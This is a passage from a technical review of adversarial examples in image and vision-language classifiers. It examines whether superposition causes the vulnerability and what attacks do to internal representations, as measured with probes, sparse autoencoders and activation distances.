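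Elhage and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition. They needed perturbations 80% as long as the input to eliminate it. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other good explanations don't involve it.

### A task whose correct answer is always known

The toy network has no classes, so it can't show whether an attack leaves the correct label unchanged. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task to test this. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, and each number is evidence for one class. The correct class is the one with the most total evidence, so the researchers can recompute it after any change to the input.

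Each network computes hidden numbers h = Wₑx and class scores z = W_d·h. It has fewer hidden numbers than classes, so the class directions must overlap. The networks were still more than 95% accurate.

The effect appears with only four classes and two hidden numbers. In this example, each class has one piece of evidence, and the class directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

| Input | Evidence for classes 1 to 4 | Hidden numbers | Scores for classes 1 to 4 | Correct class | Network's answer |
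|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacked | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, −0.1, −0.2 | 1 | 2 |

The attack adds evidence for class 3 even though its target is class 2. Classes 1 and 3 have opposite directions, so evidence for class 3 cancels evidence for class 1.

We can derive the best perturbation in two steps. A change δ to the input moves the hidden numbers by Wₑδ. If w_c is the row of W_d that reads class c, the score of class k therefore rises relative to that of class j by (w_k − w_j)·Wₑδ. For a δ of fixed length, this is largest when δ is parallel to the vector that multiplies it, which gives

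δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j).

Each input number changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and w_k − w_j. For the attack from class 1 to class 2 in the table, the four overlaps are −1, 1, 1 and −1. The attack follows this pattern except for class 4, whose evidence is already zero and can't fall.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the perturbations that PGD found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for 6 classes and 2 hidden numbers, 0.96 for 30 and 10, and 0.92 for 90 and 30. They conclude that PGD systematically exploits superposition. The match alone is weak evidence for that, because the formula is the gradient of the score difference, and PGD follows gradients. In a linear network, the two would agree even without superposition.

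The control experiments are more convincing. With as many hidden numbers as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because changing the network's answer required changing the correct class too. When one class direction was at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class. With two hidden numbers, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. Some of that fall may have occurred because near-ties are more common when there are more classes.

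They describe superposition as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. "Sufficient" is slightly too strong if it means that superposition always causes errors. Suppose three class directions lie 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. Each class's score is then 1.5 times its own evidence minus half the total evidence, so the class with the most evidence always has the highest score. This network has more features than dimensions but no adversarial examples. The experiments show that superposition can cause adversarial examples on its own.

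### Why attacks would transfer

If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the directions overlap by the same amounts in both networks, and the best perturbation is the same for both. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether similar training data lead networks to similar arrangements. When the pieces of evidence occurred independently, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence came in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When they placed the classes on a ring and made neighbours tend to occur together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred.

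Their explanation is that features that often occur together must not interfere with each other, so correlations in the data restrict how a network can arrange its features. This gives a reason, missing from Chen and Liu's theory, for separately trained networks to be vulnerable in the same directions. It also allows for perturbations like Nakkiran's, which might exploit overlaps peculiar to one network.

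Image classifiers partly fit this account. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, on CIFAR-10. Networks with different random starts had similar patterns of overlap between classes, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. But when they fine-tuned a pretrained network until it was almost perfect on CIFAR-10, the classes came out in a different order each time. If attacks transfer because of how the class directions are arranged, they should transfer poorly between those fine-tuned networks, despite their shared pretraining.

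### Overlap in vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues controlled the overlap in the vision transformers by inserting a narrow layer just before the class scores. In one attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car", the perturbation also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score. They tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects on classes other than the original and target. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two numbers and 0.16 when it had ten. ResNet-50 and a third kind of network showed the same trend.

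Both sides of this comparison depend on the same class directions, so any successful attack would produce some correlation. A rough baseline calculation assumes that the class directions are evenly spread and that the attack moves the narrow layer's numbers in a random direction that favours the target over the original class. With those two classes included, the average correlation would be about 0.64 with two numbers and 0.26 with ten. The measured 0.89 is clearly higher, but the extra dimensions alone would account for much of the decline.

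Reducing the overlap also barely improved robustness. As the narrow layer grew from two numbers to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under perturbations of up to 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack fell from about 20% to 15%.

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that a general lack of capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability. The figures also suggest that overlap between class directions isn't the main reason these networks are easy to fool. Overlap in earlier layers, which the narrow layer didn't control, could still matter.

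L2 regularisation had an effect similar to narrowing the layer. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger regularisation reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues infer that standard regularisation may create vulnerabilities, whereas Melamed and colleagues recommend it for removing leftover random weights. Both could be right, since the penalty may remove weights in directions that the data don't use while packing the classes more tightly into the remaining directions. But the correlation describes the pattern of an attack, not how easily it succeeds, so this experiment doesn't show that regularisation made the networks less robust.

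### Changing superposition and changing robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis looked for causation in both directions between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. They trained 30 copies of a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy network, with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, on data of different sparsity. The networks that stored more features were more vulnerable. The experiment changed superposition only indirectly, by changing the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should, if anything, hide the effect, because sparser inputs leave fewer active units for an attack to act through.

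Networks adversarially trained on the same kinds of data were more robust and stored fewer features than the ordinary networks, whose average overlap was about twice as large.

Vulnerability depended on more than the number of features. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, and vulnerability fell when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are more vulnerable to attack than others, which fits the three-class example.

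For ResNet18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, they could test whether superposition varied with the amount of adversarial training, but they had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether robustness followed. They also couldn't measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features in a large learned dictionary. The more features overlap, the worse this reconstruction should be.

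The sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks better, using the same number of active features. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of an explanation that doesn't involve superposition. One such explanation might be that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, so its activations vary in fewer directions. Those activations could be easier to reconstruct regardless of how much the features overlap.

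### Which outcome the results support

The best evidence for an unnatural state comes from the same ResNet18 study. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated an average of 126 sparse-autoencoder features, while images attacked with PGD activated 351. The clean average had a reported standard error of 0.068 across 100,000 images, which implies a standard deviation of about 22, so the average attacked image was about ten standard deviations above the clean average.

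This doesn't hold for every attack, since a one-step attack raised the average only to 128. The count may also overstate how unusual the combination of features is. The sparse autoencoder learned from clean images, and PGD may make the activations larger, which could switch on many features without any interference.

The four-class network shows that the outcomes can be hard to separate. The attacked input produces the hidden numbers (0.1, 0.2). An input with evidence of 0.1 for class 1 and 0.2 for class 2 produces the same numbers, and its correct class is 2. The attack therefore causes a full switch in the hidden layer, although the input itself has an unusual combination of three weak pieces of evidence. This isn't a readout error, because no readout could classify both inputs correctly.

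The toy networks are evidence against a pure readout error, but they don't show whether to expect a full switch or an unnatural state in full-scale models, because a layer with two numbers has little room for unnatural states compared with a layer with hundreds.

### Neurons that look cleaner than expected

Researchers came to suspect superposition partly because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that this neuron detects a V shape. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

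Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

Several studies of language models are consistent with Cammarata's essay. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellows programme, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are predictable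 and can be described concisely. Lewis co-wrote both that paper and the one on superposition and adversarial examples.

Neurons with mixed meanings are not strong evidence for superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that they also arise in networks with capacity to spare, and Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, warns against equating the two. Clean neurons are better evidence against superposition. If a layer stored more features than it has neurons, some neurons would have to be mixed, so a layer of mostly clean neurons probably has little superposition among them.

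Superposition can still occur elsewhere in such a network. As Stevinson and colleagues note, ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers, so the class directions can't all be at right angles. The typical overlap can be as small as 0.03. But if an attacker could raise the evidence for each class separately, 999 overlaps of that size would together have almost as much influence on a class's score as the evidence for the class itself. Someone looking for a neuron's main function on ordinary inputs could easily miss effects this weak.

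Cammarata's networks would make a good test of whether superposition among neurons is a major cause of adversarial examples. If it is, the networks with clean neurons should be much harder to fool than InceptionV1, which has the same size and training data.

### Rival accounts or two levels of one account

Stevinson and colleagues say that perturbations exploiting superposition will generally be off-manifold, because natural data don't activate features in the necessary combinations. On this view, the geometric account describes where an attacked input lies, and the feature-overlap account explains why the network gets that same input wrong.

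Feature overlap also helps explain why some off-manifold directions are dangerous and most aren't. In the earlier example, raising 100 overlapping features by 0.1 each changed the readout by 1. If each feature instead rose or fell by 0.1 at random, most of the interference would cancel, and the readout would typically change by about 0.1. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues' classifier still classified about half of the digits correctly under heavy random noise.

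A network can also be vulnerable off the manifold without having overlapping features. The 100-input classifier is vulnerable this way even though it has only one feature to encode. Melamed and colleagues' networks with leftover random weights are also vulnerable, whether or not their features overlap.

Conversely, superposition can cause errors on the manifold. When the pieces of evidence in Stevinson and colleagues' task are independent, any combination of values can occur, so the data have codimension zero. If each piece were present 10% of the time, about 0.4% of four-class inputs would have exactly three pieces, like the attacked input in the table. That input is therefore on-manifold, though unusual. Widening the hidden layer removes such adversarial examples without changing the data, so overlap, not codimension, causes them in this task.

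In the vision transformers, by contrast, reducing the overlap between class directions fivefold barely changed robustness. To find out how much overlap contributes in a real network, researchers would have to change superposition in all its layers without changing the data, and Gorton and Lewis knew of no way to do that.

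## What happens inside trained vision and vision-language models

Since the features of a full-scale image model are unknown, researchers can't look up which ones an attack has changed. *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) pointed out that most attacks target only the model's output, which leaves their effect on the deeper layers unclear. Researchers have tried several ways to measure this effect, each of which misses some part of it.

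| Instrument | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between activations | How far an attack moves a layer | Whether the movement affects the label |
| Nearest neighbours | Which real images the activations most resemble | Small unnatural components |
| Probe | Whether a chosen property is still readable | Whether the network uses that property |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which features in a learned dictionary change | Changes that the dictionary has no feature for |

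### Copying the activations of another image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attacked the activations directly instead of the label. They took a source image, such as a car, and an unrelated guide image, such as a dog. They then searched for the picture I that minimises

‖φ(I) − φ(guide)‖², with no pixel value more than δ from the source,

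where φ(I) is the list of activations at a chosen layer. With δ set to 10 of 255 levels, the change was barely visible and contained no recognisable trace of the guide.

Most of their tests used Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier whose last hidden layer has 4,096 activations. When they targeted that layer, the attacked image was only 12% as far from the guide as the source had been. In a test on 100 image pairs, the network gave the attacked image the guide's label 95% of the time and never gave it the source's label, although the search did not use labels.

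They also tested whether these activations look like those of a real image. In 71% of pairs, the attacked image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among real images, and in 95% they shared at least two. In another test, they fitted a Gaussian distribution, centred on the guide, to 15 of the guide's close neighbours. The attacked image fitted this distribution well, so they concluded that its activations are typical of natural images.

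This conclusion is a little too strong. The search had already placed the attacked image close to the guide, and any point close enough to a real image will share its neighbours. It will also score well under a Gaussian centred on that image, unless the remaining gap lies in an unusual direction. Fifteen neighbours can reveal at most 15 directions of normal variation out of 4,096, so the test provides little evidence about which other directions are unusual. The panda's perturbation is tiny compared with the distance between photographs, yet it seems to leave the data manifold.

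Even so, the result shows that attacks can change a network's internal representation, not just fool its readout. Caffenet computes its class scores from the last hidden layer, where the attacked car is almost identical to the dog. A different readout could recover the car only from the remaining 12% of the distance. Of the three possible outcomes (a readout error, a full switch and an unnatural state), this is very close to a full switch.

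But ordinary attacks may not do the same. Sabour and colleagues ran similar tests on images made with Szegedy and colleagues' search, which aims only to produce a wrong label. The activations of those images weren't especially close to their nearest real neighbour, and a Gaussian around that neighbour described them poorly, which suggests that these attacks put the network in an unnatural state.

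It is also unclear whether a matching attack works by activating the features of a dog. In untrained networks, the search reduced the distance at the last hidden layer to the same 12% with random orthogonal weights, and to 26% with ordinary random weights. An untrained network has learned no dog features, so the ability to match another image's activations may come largely from the architecture. The match was also specific to the attacked network. Other networks misclassified 54% of the attacked images on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

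Local linearity doesn't explain the match either. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, the search never reduced the distance to the guide below 80%. The networks Shamir and colleagues studied were nearly linear over the short distances needed to change a label, but copying all of an image's activations seems to require larger, nonlinear changes.

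### How small changes grow with depth

Szegedy and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that each layer can slightly enlarge a change, and that these increases multiply from layer to layer. If each of ten layers increases the size of a change by 50%, it ends up about 58 times as large.

Sabour and colleagues found something similar in Caffenet when they compared the units active for the source image with those active for the attacked one. The table shows the number of units active for both images as a share of those active for either.

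| Layer | Ordinary attack on the label | Attack on the activations |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 94% | 78% |
| Third convolutional layer | 85% | 60% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 70% | 33% |
| Last hidden layer | 39% | 12% |

The attack on the activations makes the last hidden layer nearly match that of an unrelated image, so two unrelated images probably share about 12% of their active units in that layer. An ordinary attack replaces many of the source image's active units but keeps far more than this rough baseline.

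Early layers are also harder to control. When Sabour and colleagues targeted the second convolutional layer with the same limit of 10 levels, the attacked image was still 66% as far from the guide as the source had been. With a limit of 25 levels, which makes the distortion easier to see, it was still 45% as far.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) suggests that this growth is uneven. It compares each clean input with a harmlessly transformed version and with an attacked version, and measures the change at every layer. Attacks often produced unusually large growth, concentrated at a few transitions between layers. The paper uses this pattern to detect attacks, but where the growth occurs doesn't show what the later activations encode.

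### Reading the original class from the middle layers

Probes can address that question more directly. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. If a simple probe succeeds, its success comes from the activations rather than the probe's own computation. But a probe that is too simple will underestimate how much information the activations contain.

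Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, fine-tuned a ResNet152 on CIFAR-10 and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the class. They then attacked the network's final prediction, with perturbations limited to the usual 8/255, and applied the probes to the attacked images.

On attacked images, the probes remained nearly as accurate as on clean images in all but the last few layers. The probability of the attacker's target class also rose only in those layers. So if an attack makes the network classify a car as a tortoise, probes on the middle layers still usually classify it as a car. This is close to a readout error, if "readout" includes the last several layers and not just the final step.

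Their next experiment makes the result harder to interpret. When they attacked individual probes instead of the final answer, the targeted probe's accuracy fell to zero, so the middle layers aren't immune to attack. But attacking a middle layer's probe mostly left the early and late probes working.

The late layers get their information through the middle ones, so if the late probes still detect the right class, the middle layer must contain enough information to identify it, even though its own probe fails. The attack must have exploited directions that the middle-layer probe uses and the later layers largely ignore. If the attack targets the final answer instead, a middle-layer probe may keep detecting the car in directions that the network doesn't use.

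Sabour and colleagues' result is consistent with this one. They matched nearly all of a layer's activations to those of another image, which is much harder than fooling one linear probe and leaves later layers with little information about the source image.

### Sparse autoencoders on attacked images

A probe tests only for properties that someone chose in advance, whereas sparse autoencoders might reveal changes that nobody thought to test for.

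In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. LLaVA-NeXT converts an image into a sequence of tokens, which a language model processes together with the question. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, of which about five were active at a time.

The researchers first changed the model's answers without altering the image. They averaged the activations for each of two ImageNet classes and added the difference between the averages to the image tokens. When the photograph showed hay bales on a farm and the new class was pizza, the model described a picnic. About 20 sparse-autoencoder features reproduced most of this effect, and the features that mattered corresponded to the two classes.

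They then used PGD to find a perturbation that made the model prefer a different class for one particular prompt. The attack usually changed hundreds of features, rather than the few relevant ones the researchers had hoped would explain the result, and those that changed most seemed unrelated to the target class. The perturbations also tended to fail when the prompt changed.

The perturbed image's internal representation looks more like an unnatural state than a full switch to a pizza representation. If the image tokens encoded a pizza the way a real photograph of one does, the model should also mention pizza when asked other questions. In models of this type, the image tokens usually come before the question, so their activations can't depend on it. The perturbation therefore probably exploits how the model uses the image to answer one particular question.

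The evidence is thin, however, because the paper describes the experiment in only three short paragraphs of an appendix, with no table and no count of the images tested. The comparison between 20 features and hundreds is also uneven. The 20 features describe an average difference between two classes, and averaging removes most of what is peculiar to each photograph. One photograph of hay bales and one of pizza might also differ in hundreds of features.

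### Distances between activations

Measuring distance is the simplest method, because it doesn't require training a probe or a dictionary. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) used it in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* to study changes that should be harmless. They shifted images by up to 16 pixels, cropped or padded them, rescaled them, rotated them by 30 degrees, or printed distracting text on them. They did not use gradient search. Across five open models, at least one of the 27 visual changes altered the answer for 23% to 52% of images, depending on the model.

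They then compared each original input with two changed versions, one that kept the model's answer and one that altered it. Across hundreds of these triplets, the changes that altered the answer moved the activations further on average at every layer than the changes that kept it. Surprisingly, for visual changes the gap narrowed in the last layers, where the different answer should be easiest to see.

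The result is mild evidence against a pure readout error, since the two kinds of change already differ in earlier layers. But Rosenfeld and colleagues don't describe matching the pairs for size or type. A 30-degree rotation probably moves the activations further than a four-pixel shift and is more likely to alter the answer. Distance also doesn't capture direction, so it can't distinguish a full switch from an unnatural state.

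Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, used distances to compare defences. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three had no defence, and the other 45 used adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks at one of five strengths, ε. The sign attack moves every pixel by ε. The L2 attack rescales the gradient to length ε. The third attack, which they call L-infinity, rescales the gradient so that only the most sensitive pixel moves by the full ε.

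When each network was tested on the attack used to train it, the networks trained with the third attack lost the least accuracy. But among the defended networks, their activations moved the most under attack, and those of the networks trained with the sign attack moved the least. Robust accuracy and activation stability therefore seemed to rank the defences in opposite orders.

Most of this disagreement comes from the unequal strength of the attacks. The table shows the results at the largest limit.

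| Training attack | Average L2 length of that attack | Accuracy lost to that attack | Accuracy lost to the sign attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2.63 | 33 points | 33 points |
| L2 | 1.50 | 40 points | 41 points |
| L-infinity | 0.64 | 17 points | 72 points |
| None | not applicable | not applicable | 86 points |

The networks trained with the third attack saw perturbations only about a quarter as long as those of the sign attack. Under the sign attack, they did much worse than the other defended networks, as expected from their activations. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that testing networks on different attacks biases the comparison. The study is therefore stronger evidence for testing every network on the same attack than for a deep conflict between accuracy and stability.

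In their undefended network, the sign attack with a limit of 16/255 reduced accuracy to 30%. For 87% of the digits, the clean version was still among the attacked version's ten nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer, out of 1,000 clean digits. At least 57% of the digits must therefore have been misclassified while staying close to their own clean versions. The attack moved the activations only about 29% of the typical distance between two digits.

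This rules out a full switch for most of those digits and is closer to a readout error. The result may not hold for larger models, since the network had only two small hidden layers and the attack took a single step. The one-step attack on Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 also disturbed its features far less than PGD did.

### On-manifold and off-manifold changes under the same instrument

The most useful comparison for the geometric account would measure on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations in the same network using the same method. Almost no such work seems to exist, even from 2025 and 2026. *A Few Large Shifts* comes close because it compares harmless transformations, which generally leave an image plausible, with attacks, which probably don't. But it doesn't measure where either kind of change lies relative to the manifold, and the harmless transformations weren't chosen to cause errors.

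Attacks can also use written words. If someone sticks a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as an iPod. This is arguably an on-manifold adversarial example, because a photograph of a labelled apple is plausible and its correct class is still "apple". *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) defends against such attacks by intervening on 495 of 49,152 sparse-autoencoder features, about 1%. The defence beat the best existing method on one of three test sets and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

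The evidence doesn't establish that on-manifold attacks act through a few relevant features and off-manifold attacks through many unrelated ones. The defence intervenes on 495 features, but an attack may change a different number, and 495 is itself in the hundreds. The written-word experiment and the one in *Line of Sight* also used different models and different sparse autoencoders.

A direct test should be feasible. Ren, Luo and Li (2026) note in *APEX* that a small input change ε moves a layer's activations by about Jε, where J is the matrix of the layer's derivatives with respect to the input. Small input changes can therefore move the activations only in some directions. On Stutz and colleagues' letters, where the manifold's tangent directions are known, researchers could calculate which activation changes come from moving along the manifold and which from leaving it. They could then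 find on-manifold and off-manifold errors and compare them using the same probes and sparse autoencoders.

### Changes to text

Text has no equivalent of a change of 8/255, because the smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces a whole token. If a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, replacing "film" with "movie" shouldn't affect the label, but replacing "good" with "bad" may reverse it. Both edits change one word, so the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether the correct label has changed. The model converts each token into a vector, and researchers can alter that vector slightly, but the result usually corresponds to no real token. The closest match to an on-manifold change is a paraphrase, which is still an ordinary sentence. Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model rephrase questions about images, most of which had a fixed set of possible answers.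 On one benchmark, about a third of the questions got a different answer for at least one phrasing. The rephrasings that altered the answer moved the activations further at every layer than those that didn't, and the gap narrowed through the network before widening again near the end. This doesn't show whether purely textual classifiers behave in the same way, and none of the rephrasings came from an adversarial search.

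### Whether the instruments work off the manifold

Probes and sparse autoencoders learn from the activations of ordinary inputs, so they may give misleading results if an attack produces activations unlike any of those. Stevinson and colleagues checked this for sparse autoencoders on CLIP's image encoder. They replaced the activations at one layer with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, let the rest of the network run, and measured its accuracy. They used images that the model classified correctly before their attack and incorrectly after it.

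| Images | No replacement | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Random noise added | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

The reconstructions preserve nearly all of the attack's effect, so the sparse autoencoder doesn't filter it out. But this doesn't show that the features have their usual meanings on attacked images. CLIP's activations at each layer consist of 768 numbers, and the dictionary has 64 times as many features. A combination of enough features could approximate almost any vector, including one that no real photograph produces.

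That provides another explanation for the hundreds of unrelated features in *Line of Sight*. The attack may really activate them, as expected if overlapping features interfere with each other. Or it may move the activations in a direction for which the dictionary has no feature, so the sparse autoencoder has to build the change from many irrelevant ones. Rajaram and colleagues found that random vectors were much harder to build from a few features than differences between classes were. Comparing attacks with random activation changes of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

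Sparse autoencoders can fail even on unattacked inputs. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced the activations for the image tokens only with the autoencoders' reconstructions, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on question-answering benchmarks fell slightly. When they replaced the activations for all tokens, it fell almost to chance. They think this happened because they had trained the autoencoders mostly on image captions, while the benchmarks used more complex multiple-choice questions.

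As with the 100-input classifier, an attack can change a probe's output by moving the activations in a direction in which clean activations hardly vary. A probe's failure on an attacked image is therefore weak evidence that the activations have lost the information, while its success is better evidence that they still contain it.

Distances, neighbours and counts of active units involve no fitted weights, so they remain valid off the manifold, although they reveal less about meaning. In Caffenet, these measures show that an ordinary attack changes the early layers little but leaves the last hidden layer in a state that doesn't closely resemble the one any real image produces. The probes in ResNet152 support the first finding, since they detect the original class until the last few layers. The best-supported conclusion is therefore that ordinary attacks on large image models produce an unnatural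 state near the output, while the original class remains readable in the middle layers. In the small MNIST network, the failure looks more like a readout error. Sabour and colleagues searched specifically for a full switch in the internal representation, and their results include the clearest case of something close to one.
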